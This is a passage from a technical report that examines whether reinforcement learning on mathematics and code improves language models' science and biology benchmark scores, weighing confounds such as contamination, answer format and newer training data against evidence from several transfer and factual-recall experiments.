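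OpenAI's smaller reasoning models follow the same pattern. On SuperGPQA, o3-mini at its highest effort setting matched o1 in science, at about 61.7%, but scored lower in medicine (51.7% against 62.3%) and history (36.8% against 61.0%). GPT-4o's November 2024 version was 21 points behind o3-mini in science but slightly ahead of it in medicine, at 52.5%. Du and colleagues suggest that the small models' uneven scores may reflect leaked test data. Missing knowledge seems a simpler explanation, since DeepSeek lists o1-mini at 7.0% and o1 at 47.0% on SimpleQA, which tests factual recall.

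A rise in biology scores between two models of unknown size could come from greater factual knowledge, and a fall could hide a benefit from reasoning training. Comparing V3 with R1 avoids this problem because they share the same base model.

#### Newer training data

Chat models also improved without becoming reasoning models. On SuperGPQA, GPT-4o rose from 39.8% to 44.4% over three versions between May and November 2024. Alibaba's Qwen-Max, which Du and colleagues class as a chat model, rose from 40.0% to 50.1% between its September 2024 and January 2025 versions. Its medicine score rose by 13.0 points, almost as much as the 13.8-point gain from V3 to R1. Du and colleagues, who could not inspect the training data, believe that developers had added more specialised knowledge to it. The newer Qwen-Max might also have learned from examples of reasoning.

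Doubao-1.5-pro, a chat model from ByteDance, scored 59.1% in medicine, less than a point below R1, but trailed it by 8 points in science. SuperGPQA, which ByteDance employees helped write, notes that Chinese developers' data may suit the test because many questions are translations from Chinese textbooks. Even so, the result shows that a high score on medical questions doesn't require a reasoning model. Comparing an old chat model with a new reasoning model risks crediting reasoning with gains that came from newer data.

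#### Contamination

A test is contaminated when its questions or answers appear in a model's training data. DeepSeek tried to prevent this by removing any text that shared a run of ten words or symbols with a test question or solution. This removed about six million texts in mathematics alone. But the filter misses paraphrases, and DeepSeek acknowledges that tests released before 2024, which include GPQA (2023), may be contaminated.

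Du and colleagues found signs of memorised answers while building SuperGPQA. Several leading models, including GPT-4o and o1-mini, often gave the same wrong answers as exercise websites, with the same wrong reasoning. The researchers had experts check questions on which models agreed on a wrong option. DeepSeek-R1 was one of the seven models used for this screening, but V3 was not. Screening could have raised R1's score if experts corrected questions it had got right, or lowered it if the researchers dropped questions that were easy for it.

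V3 and R1 share the same base model, so any test questions leaked into the pretraining data would have reached both equally. The leak could still widen the gap between their scores. If a long chain of thought helps a model recall a fact about cells, it can also help the model recall the answer to a test question it has seen. Either kind of recall would raise the score, but only recalling the fact would help with a new question.

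#### Science questions in the reasoning training

The most serious problem for the causal claim is that DeepSeek's reinforcement learning included 22,000 science questions. They made up about a quarter of its reasoning questions and had four to eight options each, so R1 was trained on the same multiple-choice format that GPQA uses. DeepSeek added 10,124 science examples in the supervised stage, about 1.3% of the total, drawn from public textbooks and online repositories. SuperGPQA's questions also come from textbooks and websites, so the two collections may overlap.

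R1-Zero would be stronger evidence of transfer if DeepSeek had trained it only on mathematics and code, but the paper is unclear about whether it did. The paper's description of R1-Zero's rewards mentions mathematics, code and logic. The appendix also includes science in the reasoning data and lists only general chat data as an addition for R1, which implies that R1-Zero was trained on the science questions too. The question counts don't resolve this, because the appendix lists about 80,000 to 90,000 reasoning questions, while the length of R1-Zero's run implies about 208,000.

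OpenAI's post describes large-scale reinforcement learning but does not identify the subjects of the training problems, so the chemistry gain from GPT-4o to o1 could come from transfer from mathematics, direct training on chemistry, or both. Neither developer's scores can distinguish between these causes.

Distillation adds another possible cause. When DeepSeek applied reinforcement learning directly to a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, the model scored 55.0% on GPQA. Fine-tuning the same base model on the 800,000 examples gave 62.1%. The fine-tuning may have improved the model's reasoning, but it could also have added facts from the larger model that the smaller one lacked.

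#### Answer format

Epoch AI explains that its GPQA test gives no points for answers in the wrong format, so some models score below random guessing. Ordinary post-training can therefore produce a large gain over a base model. On SuperGPQA, V3 scored 47.7% and its base model 32.1%, a gap about as large as that between V3 and R1. Du and colleagues gave the base model five worked examples to show it the format, which should have reduced the problem but may not have removed it.

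Better answer formatting probably doesn't explain R1-Zero's high GPQA score. R1-Zero scored 46.6% on a test of instruction following, far below V3's 86.1%, yet it beat V3 on GPQA by almost 17 points. It scored 7 points lower than V3 on MMLU-Pro, another multiple-choice test, and poor formatting may have contributed to that gap.

### Reasoning on and off in the same model

Some models let the user turn extended reasoning on or off, or set how much the model does. Comparing scores between settings avoids several of the problems above because the parameters are the same. Size, pretraining data, stored knowledge and any exposure to leaked test questions are therefore also the same.

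What the comparison measures, though, is the effect of using a chain of thought, which is different from the effect of having trained the model to write one. The following scores are invented to show the difference:

| | Answers directly | Writes a chain of thought |
|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 50% | 54% |
| After reasoning training | 53% | 65% |

Switching reasoning on in the trained model raises its score from 53% to 65%. The untrained model would have scored 50% answering directly and 54% with a chain of thought, so training raised the score by 3 points for direct answers and 11 points with a chain of thought. Only someone with access to the model from before reasoning training can measure those two effects. Developers may also train a model's direct answers separately, in which case its score with reasoning off doesn't show how the earlier model would have scored.

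Comparing a model's scores with reasoning turned on and off can't show which training problems mattered. If the developer trained the model on both mathematics and biology questions, both have shaped the model in both settings.

Du and colleagues tested o3-mini at three levels of reasoning effort. Even the lowest level involves some reasoning, so they compared less reasoning with more.

| Discipline | Low effort | Medium effort | High effort | Gain from low to high |
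|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science | 53.2% | 58.8% | 61.7% | 8.5 points |
| Engineering | 48.2% | 53.8% | 56.4% | 8.2 points |
| Medicine | 48.1% | 50.3% | 51.7% | 3.6 points |
| Agronomy | 37.3% | 40.6% | 41.0% | 3.7 points |

More reasoning raised scores in all four disciplines, but by less than half as much in medicine and agronomy as in science and engineering. Calculation probably explains part of this gap, but not all of it, because law gained 5.9 points with hardly any calculation. Across all disciplines, scores rose by 12.6 points on hard questions and 4.3 points on easy ones.

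In medicine, o3-mini gained 3.6 points from extra reasoning effort, whereas R1 was 13.8 points ahead of V3. These are different models, and o3-mini may already do the most useful reasoning at its low setting. But if longer chains of reasoning add little on medical questions, a good part of R1's lead may have come from something else in its post-training, such as the thousands of biology questions it practised on.

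## Experiments that train on mathematics or code alone and test on science

Several groups have tested directly how much mathematics training contributes to science results, which the scores of released models can't show. They trained base models on mathematics alone and gave them the same science tests before and after the training.

The results vary widely. After RLVR on mathematics alone, GPQA scores rose by almost 19 points in one model and fell by 10 in another. Scores on a healthcare exam, the closest of these tests to biology, hardly changed on average.

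### Mathematics training of Qwen3-14B-Base

Huan and colleagues ran the most detailed of these experiments on Qwen3-14B-Base, an open model from Alibaba with 14 billion parameters. They collected 47,000 mathematics problems and used them for both RLVR and SFT. The RLVR run took 140 steps, with 512 problems per step and 16 answers per problem, for a total of about 1.1 million scored answers.

One SFT model was trained on solutions that the larger Qwen3-32B wrote in its thinking mode, which produces a long chain of thought. The other was trained on solutions that Qwen3-32B wrote with that mode off.

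| Test | Base model | RLVR | SFT, thinking on | SFT, thinking off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 13.0% | 55.7% | 52.0% | 16.0% |
| MATH500 (mathematics) | 60.4% | 87.8% | 85.0% | 77.2% |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 42.6% | 57.7% | 55.9% | 48.7% |
| HeadQA (healthcare exams) | 37.6% | 40.2% | 34.8% | 35.0% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 29.7% | 40.6% | 21.9% | 23.5% |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 69.2% | 70.0% | 42.3% | 41.4% |

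RLVR raised the GPQA score by 15.1 points, or about 30 of the 198 questions, which is roughly three times the gain's standard error. This is the clearest evidence in these experiments that mathematics training alone can raise a science score. It is weak evidence of transfer to biology, because the chemistry and physics questions could account for the whole gain.

HeadQA is more informative than GPQA. Its multiple-choice questions come from exams that certify healthcare specialists and cover biology, medicine, pharmacology, chemistry, nursing and psychology. RLVR raised the HeadQA score by only 2.6 points, and both SFT models scored lower than the base model. On GPQA, RLVR beat the better SFT model by 1.8 points, or three to four questions, which is well within random error.

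This version of HeadQA may not measure ability well. All 30 models that Huan and colleagues tested on it scored between 26.3% and 45.6%. Alibaba's post-trained Qwen3-14B, with thinking on, scored 65.0% on GPQA but 35.2% on HeadQA, below its base model's score on that exam. The researchers used different testing software for the two exams. If the HeadQA set-up gave models little benefit from a chain of thought, the 2.6-point gain understates the effect of mathematics training.

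General-Reasoner, which also started from Qwen3-14B-Base, did improve on HeadQA after reinforcement learning on questions from many fields, including mathematics, chemistry and business. It scored 44.0%, a gain of 6.4 points. On GPQA it scored 56.1%, slightly below the mathematics-only model. The two training runs differed in other ways, but the comparison suggests that broader training questions helped on HeadQA, a healthcare exam, but not on GPQA.

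### The Transferability Index

Huan and colleagues summarise transfer in one number, the Transferability Index. For each test they compute a relative gain, which is the change in score divided by the base model's score. A rise from 40% to 50%, for example, is a relative gain of 25%. They then average the gains within each group of tests and compare the groups:

Transferability Index = 100 × (mean relative gain on other tests) ÷ (mean relative gain on mathematics tests)

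An index of 100 means that scores elsewhere rose in the same proportion as mathematics scores. A negative index means that scores elsewhere fell while mathematics scores rose. The "other reasoning" group contains GPQA, HeadQA, LiveCodeBench and ACPBench, which consists of multiple-choice questions about planning.

The scores of the RLVR model give these relative gains:

| Test | Before | After | Relative gain |
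|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 13.0% | 55.7% | 328% |
| AIME 2025 | 9.3% | 38.0% | 309% |
| MATH500 | 60.4% | 87.8% | 45% |
| OlympiadBench | 27.9% | 33.8% | 21% |
| **Mathematics, mean** | | | **175.9%** |
| GPQA Diamond | 42.6% | 57.7% | 35% |
| LiveCodeBench | 29.7% | 40.6% | 37% |
| ACPBench | 10.7% | 65.4% | 511% |
| HeadQA | 37.6% | 40.2% | 7% |
| **Other reasoning, mean** | | | **147.6%** |

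Dividing 147.6 by 175.9 gives an index of 83.9, but the paper prints 79.6. The same formula exactly reproduces several of the paper's other indices, so the printed figure probably comes from a slightly different set of scores.

The planning test, ACPBench, matters much more than this discrepancy because it supplies 87% of the total relative gain in its group. The base model scored 10.7%, which is lower than random guessing would score even with eight options per question, so most of its answers were probably in a form the software couldn't read. All three trained models scored between 65% and 69%, although they had learned very different amounts of mathematics. Such similar scores would be expected if the models had mainly learned how to present an answer.

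| Model | Printed index | Recalculated index | Index without ACPBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLVR | 79.6 | 83.9 | 15.0 |
| SFT, thinking on | 68.6 | 85.7 | −0.5 |
| SFT, thinking off | 741.5 | 741.5 | −24.9 |

The recalculated index puts the first SFT model slightly ahead of the RLVR model if ACPBench is included. Without ACPBench, the RLVR model is clearly better, as Huan and colleagues conclude, but the transfer is much smaller than the printed index would indicate. The RLVR model's index would be 20 on GPQA alone and 4 on HeadQA alone.

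The index has another weakness. It is a ratio, so it becomes very large when a model improves little in mathematics. The SFT model trained with thinking off made the smallest mathematics gains of the three and has by far the highest index, 741.5. The comparisons below use gains in percentage points, which are easier to interpret.

### How much each method changed the model

Huan and colleagues also measured how much each method changed the model. They had a trained model write an answer, then looked up where each token ranked among the base model's likely next tokens. The average token had moved by about one place after RLVR and by more than ten after SFT with thinking off.

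In one example, a short word problem about weights, 15 tokens in the RLVR model's answer had changed rank. Most were ordinary words for setting out an argument, such as "define" and "now". In the answer from the SFT model trained with thinking on, 390 tokens had changed rank, partly because the answer was much longer.

These measurements fit the idea that RLVR on mathematics mostly changes how a model uses the knowledge it already has. If the small HeadQA gain is real, it more likely comes from better recall or inference than from new facts. A later section covers experiments designed to distinguish these causes.

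A difference in learning rate, which sets the size of each update, complicates the comparison with SFT. Huan and colleagues used a rate 50 times higher for SFT than for RLVR, and larger updates can change a model more and damage more of its other abilities, whatever it is learning. However, their survey of released models found a pattern similar to the experiment's. On a group of tests that need little reasoning, such as answering questions about a passage, all nine SFT models scored worse than the models they started from, while five of the six models trained by reinforcement learning scored better.

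### GPQA and HeadQA after mathematics-only training

The same survey contains more before-and-after pairs, because several released models were trained with reinforcement learning on mathematics directly from a base model. Four pairs come from the SimpleRL project and one from the project behind *DAPO*. The table also includes an experiment from *When Domains Interact* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which trained a smaller model on 5,000 mathematics problems.

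| Starting model | Mathematics training | AIME 2024 gain | GPQA before | GPQA after | GPQA gain | HeadQA gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | SimpleRL | +0.3 | 2.5% | 4.5% | +2.0 | +0.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | SimpleRL | 0.0 | 2.4% | 5.6% | +3.2 | +0.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | SimpleRL | +12.4 | 37.5% | 29.3% | −8.2 | −4.3 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | SimpleRL | +3.3 | 49.2% | 39.1% | −10.1 | +1.1 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | DAPO | +46.3 | 33.8% | 52.5% | +18.7 | −0.4 |
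| Qwen3-14B-Base | Huan and colleagues, 47,000 problems | +42.7 | 42.6% | 57.7% | +15.1 | +2.6 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | *When Domains Interact*, 5,000 problems | – | 10.7% | 19.6% | +9.0 | – |

The two models that improved most at competition mathematics also gained the most on GPQA. Both solved about one AIME problem in eight or nine before training and more than half afterward. The models that improved less at mathematics gained little on GPQA or scored lower than before. This pattern suggests that transfer appears only after training has substantially changed how a model reasons, which would explain why short or gentle runs don't produce it. Seven runs with different training recipes can't establish this, and model size could explain some of the pattern.

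Across the six models with HeadQA scores, the average change is almost exactly zero. The DAPO model's HeadQA score fell by 0.4 points, even though the model gained 46 points on AIME and 19 on GPQA.

Results on the two tests diverge even more after SFT. Huan and colleagues list scores for 11 SFT models, not all of which had trained on mathematics alone. GPQA scores rose for all 11, while HeadQA scores fell for all but a version of General-Reasoner, whose training examples came from many fields. Reasoning training therefore appears to help with science if judged by GPQA alone, but to slightly harm knowledge of medicine and biology if judged by HeadQA alone. The gap may reflect the subjects tested, since GPQA has more questions that call for calculation in physics and chemistry. It may also reflect how HeadQA was scored, which is in doubt.

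### Mathematics compared with other training subjects

A rise in science scores after mathematics training is more meaningful if other kinds of training produce a smaller rise. *When Domains Interact* allows this comparison because it trained separate copies of Qwen3-4B-Base on mathematics, science, logic and puzzles, with 5,000 questions for each. The science questions were multiple-choice, like those in GPQA. The logic problems all involved people who either always tell the truth or always lie. The puzzles came in 36 types.

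| Training subject | GPQA at start | GPQA at end | GPQA gain | MATH500 gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 10.7% | 19.6% | +9.0 | +25.7 |
| Logic | 8.1% | 21.5% | +13.4 | +24.2 |
| Puzzles | 10.7% | 29.2% | +18.5 | +18.2 |
| Science | 9.6% | 36.9% | +27.3 | +20.8 |

Of the four kinds of training, mathematics raised science scores the least. Training on puzzles, which contain no science, produced about two-thirds of the gain that training on science questions did. Puzzles about truth-tellers and liars also raised the MATH500 score almost as much as training on mathematics did. Wang Yang and colleagues think that pretraining had included so much mathematics that almost any reinforcement learning could bring out the model's skill at it. A simpler possibility is that all four kinds of training taught the model to finish an answer properly.

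#### Training on mathematics after science

The order of training also mattered. A model trained only on science reached 38.3% on GPQA in the final tests. Training it on mathematics afterwards lowered the score to 25.4%, about what guessing among four options would give. Training it on logic or puzzles instead lowered the score by less than one point, so additional training alone does not explain the drop. When mathematics came before science, the model reached 40.8%, slightly better than with science alone.

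The researchers repeated the comparison with mathematics, science and a third subject, either puzzles or logic, in every possible order. Final GPQA scores were between 26% and 32% in the six runs with science before mathematics, and between 36% and 39% in the six with mathematics before science. Training on all three subjects at once gave 40% to 42%.

This is good evidence that mathematics training can undo gains in science, at least in a model with 4 billion parameters. The researchers do not identify the cause. The model may have lost some ability to reason about science, or it may have learned from mathematics to answer in ways that do not suit a multiple-choice exam, such as ending with a number. Either way, a developer could avoid most of the loss by mixing the subjects.

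#### Training on code alone

In *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5 base models with 7 and 32 billion parameters separately on each of six domains: mathematics, code, science, logic, tables, and "simulation", which means predicting a program's inputs or outputs without running it. For each domain, they used 3,000 questions from Guru, a training collection they built.

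Scores in mathematics, code and science rose readily after training on other domains. Scores in logic, simulation and tables rose much less unless the model had trained on those tasks. The pattern was similar at both model sizes. Cheng and colleagues attribute it to the pretraining data, which contained a lot of mathematics, code and science and relatively little of the other three. On that account, training on one subject can bring out knowledge of another if the base model already has it. Published biology is plentiful, so biology scores could also rise after training on other domains, but the experiment did not test biology separately.

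The tests during training used at most 200 questions per task. With 200 questions and 50% accuracy, the standard error is about 3.5 points, so the experiment can show a broad pattern across domains but not small differences, such as whether code or mathematics training helps slightly more with science.

#### Gradient alignment between domains

In *Transferability for General Reasoning*, Yongjin Yang and colleagues ranked mathematics and code among the least useful domains for improving the others. They used smaller models, Qwen3-1.7B-Base and Llama3.2-3B-Instruct, and 1,000 questions per domain from a suite based on Guru. In one comparison, training on tables raised simulation scores by 14.6 points, compared with 5.0 for training on mathematics.

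They also estimated transfer while training was under way. Each training step has a gradient, a list of numbers that gives the direction in which to change the parameters. Suppose a step on mathematics changes the parameters by −η × g(maths), where η is the learning rate. For a small step, the effect on science is approximately:

change in science loss ≈ −η × g(maths) · g(science)

The loss is the quantity that training is meant to reduce. The dot product on the right is positive if the two gradients point in broadly the same direction, so that training on mathematics also improves performance on science, and negative if they point in opposing directions. If they are at right angles, training on one subject has no immediate effect on the other.

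The researchers compared the directions of gradients using the cosine of the angle between them, which runs from −1 to 1. To save computation, they used only the network's last four layers, compressed each gradient to 4,096 numbers, and averaged the results over recent steps. No pair of domains had a cosine much above 0.15. At that value, a training step for one domain gives a second domain at most about 15% of the immediate benefit of an equally long step in the second domain's own direction. Mathematics and code had negative cosines with nearly every other domain, and the most negative with each other.

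Yang and colleagues suggest that pretraining already includes so much mathematics and code that further training on them only sharpens specialised skills. This is compatible with what Cheng and colleagues found. Performance in a subject that dominates pretraining may improve easily when a model is trained on other subjects, while training on that subject may do little for the others.

These cosines are weak evidence about biology. The ranking averages over all the other domains, including logic and tables, so mathematics could rank low overall and still help with science. Gradients from small batches are noisy, which pushes cosines towards zero and makes domains look less related than they are. Finally, the formula predicts only the effect of one small training step, but a long run might teach a habit, such as checking one's work, that helps in other domains only once well established.

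### Answer format and scientific skill

Qwen3-4B-Base began *When Domains Interact* with a GPQA score of about 10%, less than half of what guessing would give. The likeliest reason is that, as in other GPQA tests, answers in the wrong format earned no points. The score then combines two quantities:

score = (share of answers that are readable) × (accuracy of the readable answers)

If the readable answers were no better than guesses, 25% of them would be correct. A score of 10.7% would then mean that 43% of answers were readable, and a score of 19.6% would mean that 78% were. The whole 9-point gain from training on mathematics could therefore come from better formatting. Better formatting alone can't explain the 27-point gain from training on science questions, because that model finished at 37%, well above guessing. But those questions had the same format as the test, so part of that gain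 probably came from practice with the format too.

The same calculation applies to Qwen3-14B-Base, which scored 42.6% before training. If 57.7% of its readable answers were already correct, then 74% of its answers were readable, and making the other 26% readable, with the same accuracy, would produce the entire gain. Huan and colleagues' ACPBench result shows that this base model could fail badly at formatting its answers as expected on at least one multiple-choice test.

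One comparison suggests that format is not the whole explanation. Alibaba's post-trained Qwen3-14B scored 90.5% on following instructions and 50.8% on GPQA with thinking off. The mathematics-only model scored much lower on following instructions, at 70.0%, but higher on GPQA, at 57.7%. The GPQA gap is about 14 questions, somewhat more than one standard error, so the evidence is modest.

To guard against this problem, Cheng and colleagues continued each run until its score levelled off, so that every trained model had time to learn the format. They also used the same prompt throughout and checked that the 32-billion-parameter model, which follows instructions better from the start, showed the same pattern. These steps make comparisons between trained models fair, but a trained model's measured gain over its base still includes improvement from learning the format, which the base model had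 no chance to do.

#### Ways to separate format from skill

The easiest remedy is to report how many answers were unreadable before and after training, along with the accuracy of the readable ones. That accuracy can be misleading, because a base model may give readable answers mainly to easy questions. Researchers can reduce this problem by giving the base model several worked examples, or by having a second model read each answer and identify the option it supports.

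A stronger test trains two copies of a model on the same mathematics problems, rewarding one for correct answers and the other, as a control, for any properly formatted answer, right or wrong. Both learn the format, so a difference between their science scores would have to come from learning to get mathematics right. This control is especially important for Qwen models. Cheng and colleagues cite earlier work in which random or even incorrect rewards raised mathematics scores much more in Qwen models than in other families. Six of the seven runs in the table above used Qwen models.

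Starting from an instruction-tuned model may help produce readable answers but does not guarantee them. In Huan and colleagues' tests, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 23.4% on GPQA, while its base model scored 37.5%.

Researchers can also sort wrong answers into unreadable answers, failures of recall and failures of inference. If mathematics training improves reasoning, failures of inference should become less common. If only unreadable answers became less common, that would suggest the gain came from better formatting.

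### Other reasons the results differ

The way researchers run a test can change a score by almost as much as the training does. Huan and colleagues measured SimpleRL's 7-billion-parameter model at 29.3% on GPQA Diamond, while Cheng and colleagues, who used different settings for sampling answers, measured it at 36.0%. The model's apparent loss of 8.2 points in Huan and colleagues' tests is only slightly larger than this 6.7-point gap, so the test set-up may explain much of the loss.

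Scores also vary between repeated runs of the same training. Few of these experiments include repeats, but Yongjin Yang and colleagues trained each of their models three times. When they trained Qwen3-1.7B on all six domains in random order, its GPQA score averaged 30.0%, with a standard deviation of 2.8 points between runs. A gain of 2 or 3 points in a single run could easily be due to chance.

Larger models may benefit more. Cheng and colleagues compared their Guru models, trained on all six domains, with Open-Reasoner-Zero, trained mainly on mathematics. All started from Qwen2.5 base models.

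| Model | Size | GPQA Diamond | SuperGPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-Reasoner-Zero | 7 billion | 37.6% | 29.8% |
| Guru | 7 billion | 40.8% | 31.8% |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero | 32 billion | 55.7% | 46.1% |
| Guru | 32 billion | 50.6% | 43.6% |

The model with broader training did slightly better in science at the smaller size, but the mathematics-focused model was ahead by 5 points on GPQA at the larger size. Size may not be the only reason for the reversal, because science made up only about 4% of Guru's training questions and the projects used different amounts of mathematics. The comparison does show that a model can score relatively high in science with little practice on science questions.

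The difficulty of the mathematics can also matter. Cheng and colleagues trained one 7-billion-parameter model on a full range of problems and another mainly on hard ones. The model trained mainly on hard problems scored higher on AIME (21.7% versus 15.8%) but lower on HumanEval, a fairly easy programming test (73.1% versus 82.3%). They did not report science scores for this comparison. If the effect extends to science, training mainly on hard mathematics might transfer less to routine biology questions than training on a full range of problems.

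### Missing measurements

None of these four studies reports a separate score for biology. GPQA has too few biology questions to provide one, and HeadQA mixes biology with nursing and psychology. SuperGPQA has 1,120 biology questions, enough to detect a gain of about 5 points. But Cheng and colleagues tested their models on a random sample of 1,000 questions from the whole set, of which about 42 would have been on biology.

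The largest model in these experiments has 32 billion parameters, about a twentieth of DeepSeek-R1's 671 billion. The gain in biology could be greater in a larger model, which stores more facts to reason with. It could also be smaller, because part of the measured gain comes from better-presented answers, and a stronger base model is less likely to lose marks for presentation.

Researchers could fill these gaps without new methods. They would need to repeat the before-and-after comparison on a large base model, with a format-only control, several runs of each version, and a thousand or more biology questions. They would then look for a gain larger than the control's on questions that involve no calculation.

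## Experiments that separate stored facts from inference

A model's biology scores can rise because it recalls facts better or because it uses them better, and the three-factor model separates recall from use. Researchers can nearly isolate recall by asking questions that need one fact and hardly any inference.

### Recall with reasoning switched on and off

In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) put such questions to three models that can answer with or without a chain of thought: Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and Alibaba's Qwen3-32B. Each model has the same stored facts in both settings. The researchers used the 1,000 questions of SimpleQA-Verified, a corrected selection from the SimpleQA test of obscure facts, and 1,000 from EntityQuestions, whose questions follow fixed templates.

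All three models did better with reasoning on. The advantage often grew as the researchers drew more answers, up to 100 per question, and reasoning nearly doubled pass@k for Qwen3-32B on SimpleQA-Verified. Neither test is multiple choice, although a model may still guess a date correctly in 100 attempts. A chain of thought evidently lets a model produce some facts it almost never produces when answering directly.

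The benefit doesn't seem to come from breaking a question into parts. About 90% of the SimpleQA-Verified questions need only one step, and those labelled as needing several steps or some reasoning gained no more than the rest. Few questions had those labels, so the comparison could have missed a moderate difference.

#### The dummy-text test

A reasoning chain might help simply because it allows extra computation. To measure that effect, Gekhman and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash generate its usual chain, then replaced the chain with the sentence "Let me think.", repeated to match the original length. The model then answered given only the question and this filler.

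Accuracy on SimpleQA-Verified rose from 20.6% with reasoning off to 26.2% with filler. On EntityQuestions it rose from 45.7% to 55.4%.

To test whether the model simply answers better in reasoning mode because its training favoured that mode, the researchers inserted the filler sentence only once. The model did worse than with the full-length filler, so the extra length itself helped. On SimpleQA-Verified, the benefit increased with filler length up to about 2,000 tokens and then declined.

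With its own chains, the same model scored 27.9% on SimpleQA-Verified and 56.9% on EntityQuestions, according to figures elsewhere in the paper. If those figures are comparable, filler alone produced about 77% of the gain on SimpleQA-Verified and 87% on EntityQuestions, so the content of the chains explains little of the gain when the model answers once. Gekhman and colleagues nevertheless credit the content with most of the benefit, because they measure it by pass@k over as many as 100 answers.

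#### Factual priming

The chains rarely contained step-by-step arguments. More often they listed candidate answers or facts related to the question. Gekhman and colleagues propose that stating related facts makes the needed one easier to recall. They call this factual priming, after the way thinking of one concept makes people quicker to recall related ones.

In a test of this idea, a language model extracted the facts from each reasoning chain and deleted any that repeated the question or gave away the answer. Gemini 2.5 Flash then received the remaining facts with reasoning switched off. They restored most of the pass@k gain from reasoning and worked considerably better than meaningless text of similar length. With reasoning on and the list of facts in place of the chain, the model did better still, and on EntityQuestions it matched full reasoning with far fewer tokens.

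In one example, the model had to name a king based on his place in the succession. It named the wrong king when it answered directly, but the right one once it had a list of his predecessors.

The earlier example of the stalled yeast culture relied on factual priming. The questions in this study covered general knowledge, so applying the result to biology is a modest extrapolation.

#### Invented intermediate facts

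A model can also make a false statement in its reasoning and then rely on it. Gekhman and colleagues sampled 100 reasoning chains per question and used a model with web search to check every fact in each chain. On SimpleQA-Verified, 41.4% of the chains whose facts were all correct led to a correct answer, compared with 26.4% of those with at least one false statement. On EntityQuestions, the figures were 71.1% and 32.2%.

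Hard questions lead to both more false statements and more wrong answers, which explains some of this gap. To account for this, the researchers compared chains written for the same question. They plotted the success rate of chains with false facts against that of chains without, and fitted a line. If false facts made no difference, the expected slope would be 1, but the slopes were 0.84 and 0.86. Random error in the measured rates would also flatten the line, so the true effect may be smaller. The comparison also does not establish which error came first, since a model already heading for a wrong answer may invent facts to support it. Inserting false facts into sound chains would be a more direct test.

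Keeping only the reasoning chains that stated facts and made no factual errors would have raised accuracy on SimpleQA-Verified from 27.9% to 31.3%. If false facts do cause wrong answers, longer chains will help least in the parts of biology where a model's knowledge is patchy.

### Rewarding correct facts without a chain of thought

In *Beyond Reasoning*, Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026) studied how training affects recall. They used GRPO to train three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on factual questions, and removed the chain of thought by telling the models to answer without reasoning. The reward was 1 if a larger model judged that the answer matched the published one, and 0 otherwise.

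The researchers also removed every test question they found that asked for the same fact as a training question, so a model could gain little on the test by memorising training answers.

| Model | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | PopQA | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 21.4% → 34.1% | 49.4% → 59.9% | 17.0% → 22.3% | 4.2% → 3.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 30.2% → 46.4% | 63.5% → 69.9% | 23.5% → 31.4% | 5.4% → 4.7% |
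| OLMo-2-7B | 22.8% → 36.9% | 54.9% → 65.9% | 21.1% → 27.5% | 3.6% → 4.3% |

The largest gains were on Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries. Qwen2.5-7B's score rose by 12.7 points, or 59% of its starting value, while SFT on the same kind of data raised it only to 23.7%. Larger models also improved. Qwen2.5-72B, for example, rose from 34.6% to 49.6%.

The models might have scored higher because they learned to exploit the grader's mistakes, but when people reviewed 200 answers, they rejected none that the grader had accepted. Training might also have taught the models what sort of answer a particular test expects. That can't be the whole explanation, because models trained on just one of Natural Questions, TriviaQA and PopQA also improved on the other two.

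#### Facts that were already within reach

To find out how accessible each fact was before training, Yang and colleagues sampled 128 answers per question from the original model. They then looked at test questions where the model's single most likely answer had been wrong. Training fixed about 52% of these questions when 9 to 16 of the 128 samples had been correct, and still fixed between 6% and 13% when none had been.

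A model can store a fact and still fail to produce it in 128 samples. If it gives the correct answer 1% of the time, the chance that the answer never appears is 0.99¹²⁸, or about 28%. At 0.5%, the chance is 53%. So the model had probably stored some of the facts that looked absent, but produced them only rarely.

The pass@k results support this reading. After training, the models did about as well with one or two sampled answers as they had with 16 or 32 before. As the number of answers rose to 256, the gap between the original and trained models narrowed substantially. The original models could already produce most of the facts that training unlocked, but finding them required sampling many answers and recognising the right one.

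This seems to conflict with Gekhman and colleagues' finding that the benefit of reasoning often grows with more samples, but the two studies changed different things. A chain of thought adds text to the model's context, which can lead it to a fact that it rarely reaches when answering directly. Rewarding direct answers mainly takes an answer the model already produces with low probability and makes it the most likely one. Neither requires the model to learn a new fact.

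The model gained most from training on questions it seemed unable to answer. Questions that it never answered correctly in 128 samples made up about 18% of the training data, but training on them alone produced 83% of the full gain. Training on questions that it usually got right produced only 31%. The model occasionally answered the hard questions correctly during training, and GRPO reinforces such rare successes most strongly.

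#### The failure on SimpleQA

None of the models improved meaningfully on SimpleQA, where they initially answered 4% to 5% of the questions correctly. Yang and colleagues attribute the lack of improvement to the models producing too few correct answers to reward.

Missing facts may be the deeper reason. When Yang and colleagues trained models on one set of questions and tested them on another, they reported notable gains for every pairing except those involving SimpleQA, which they set aside. A model trained on Natural Questions receives plenty of rewards, so if its better recall still doesn't help on SimpleQA, a model with 7 or 8 billion parameters probably hasn't stored many of the facts SimpleQA asks for. The much larger DeepSeek-R1-Zero did improve on SimpleQA, although it also wrote a chain of thought.

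Specialist biology questions could resemble either Natural Questions or SimpleQA. A model may have stored facts that appear in many textbooks and papers but have trouble recalling them, as with Natural Questions, and reinforcement learning could then make recall reliable. A finding reported in one obscure paper is more like a SimpleQA answer, and a small model may not have stored it.

Yang and colleagues trained their models on factual questions, so their results show that RLVR can improve recall, but not whether mathematics training does. Testing that would require measuring recall before and after mathematics training.

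### Recall in existing reasoning models

Models already trained to reason provide indirect evidence. If training on mathematics and code had maximized their recall, neither a better prompt nor further training should improve it much. Ma and Hewitt (2026) tested both approaches in *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*.

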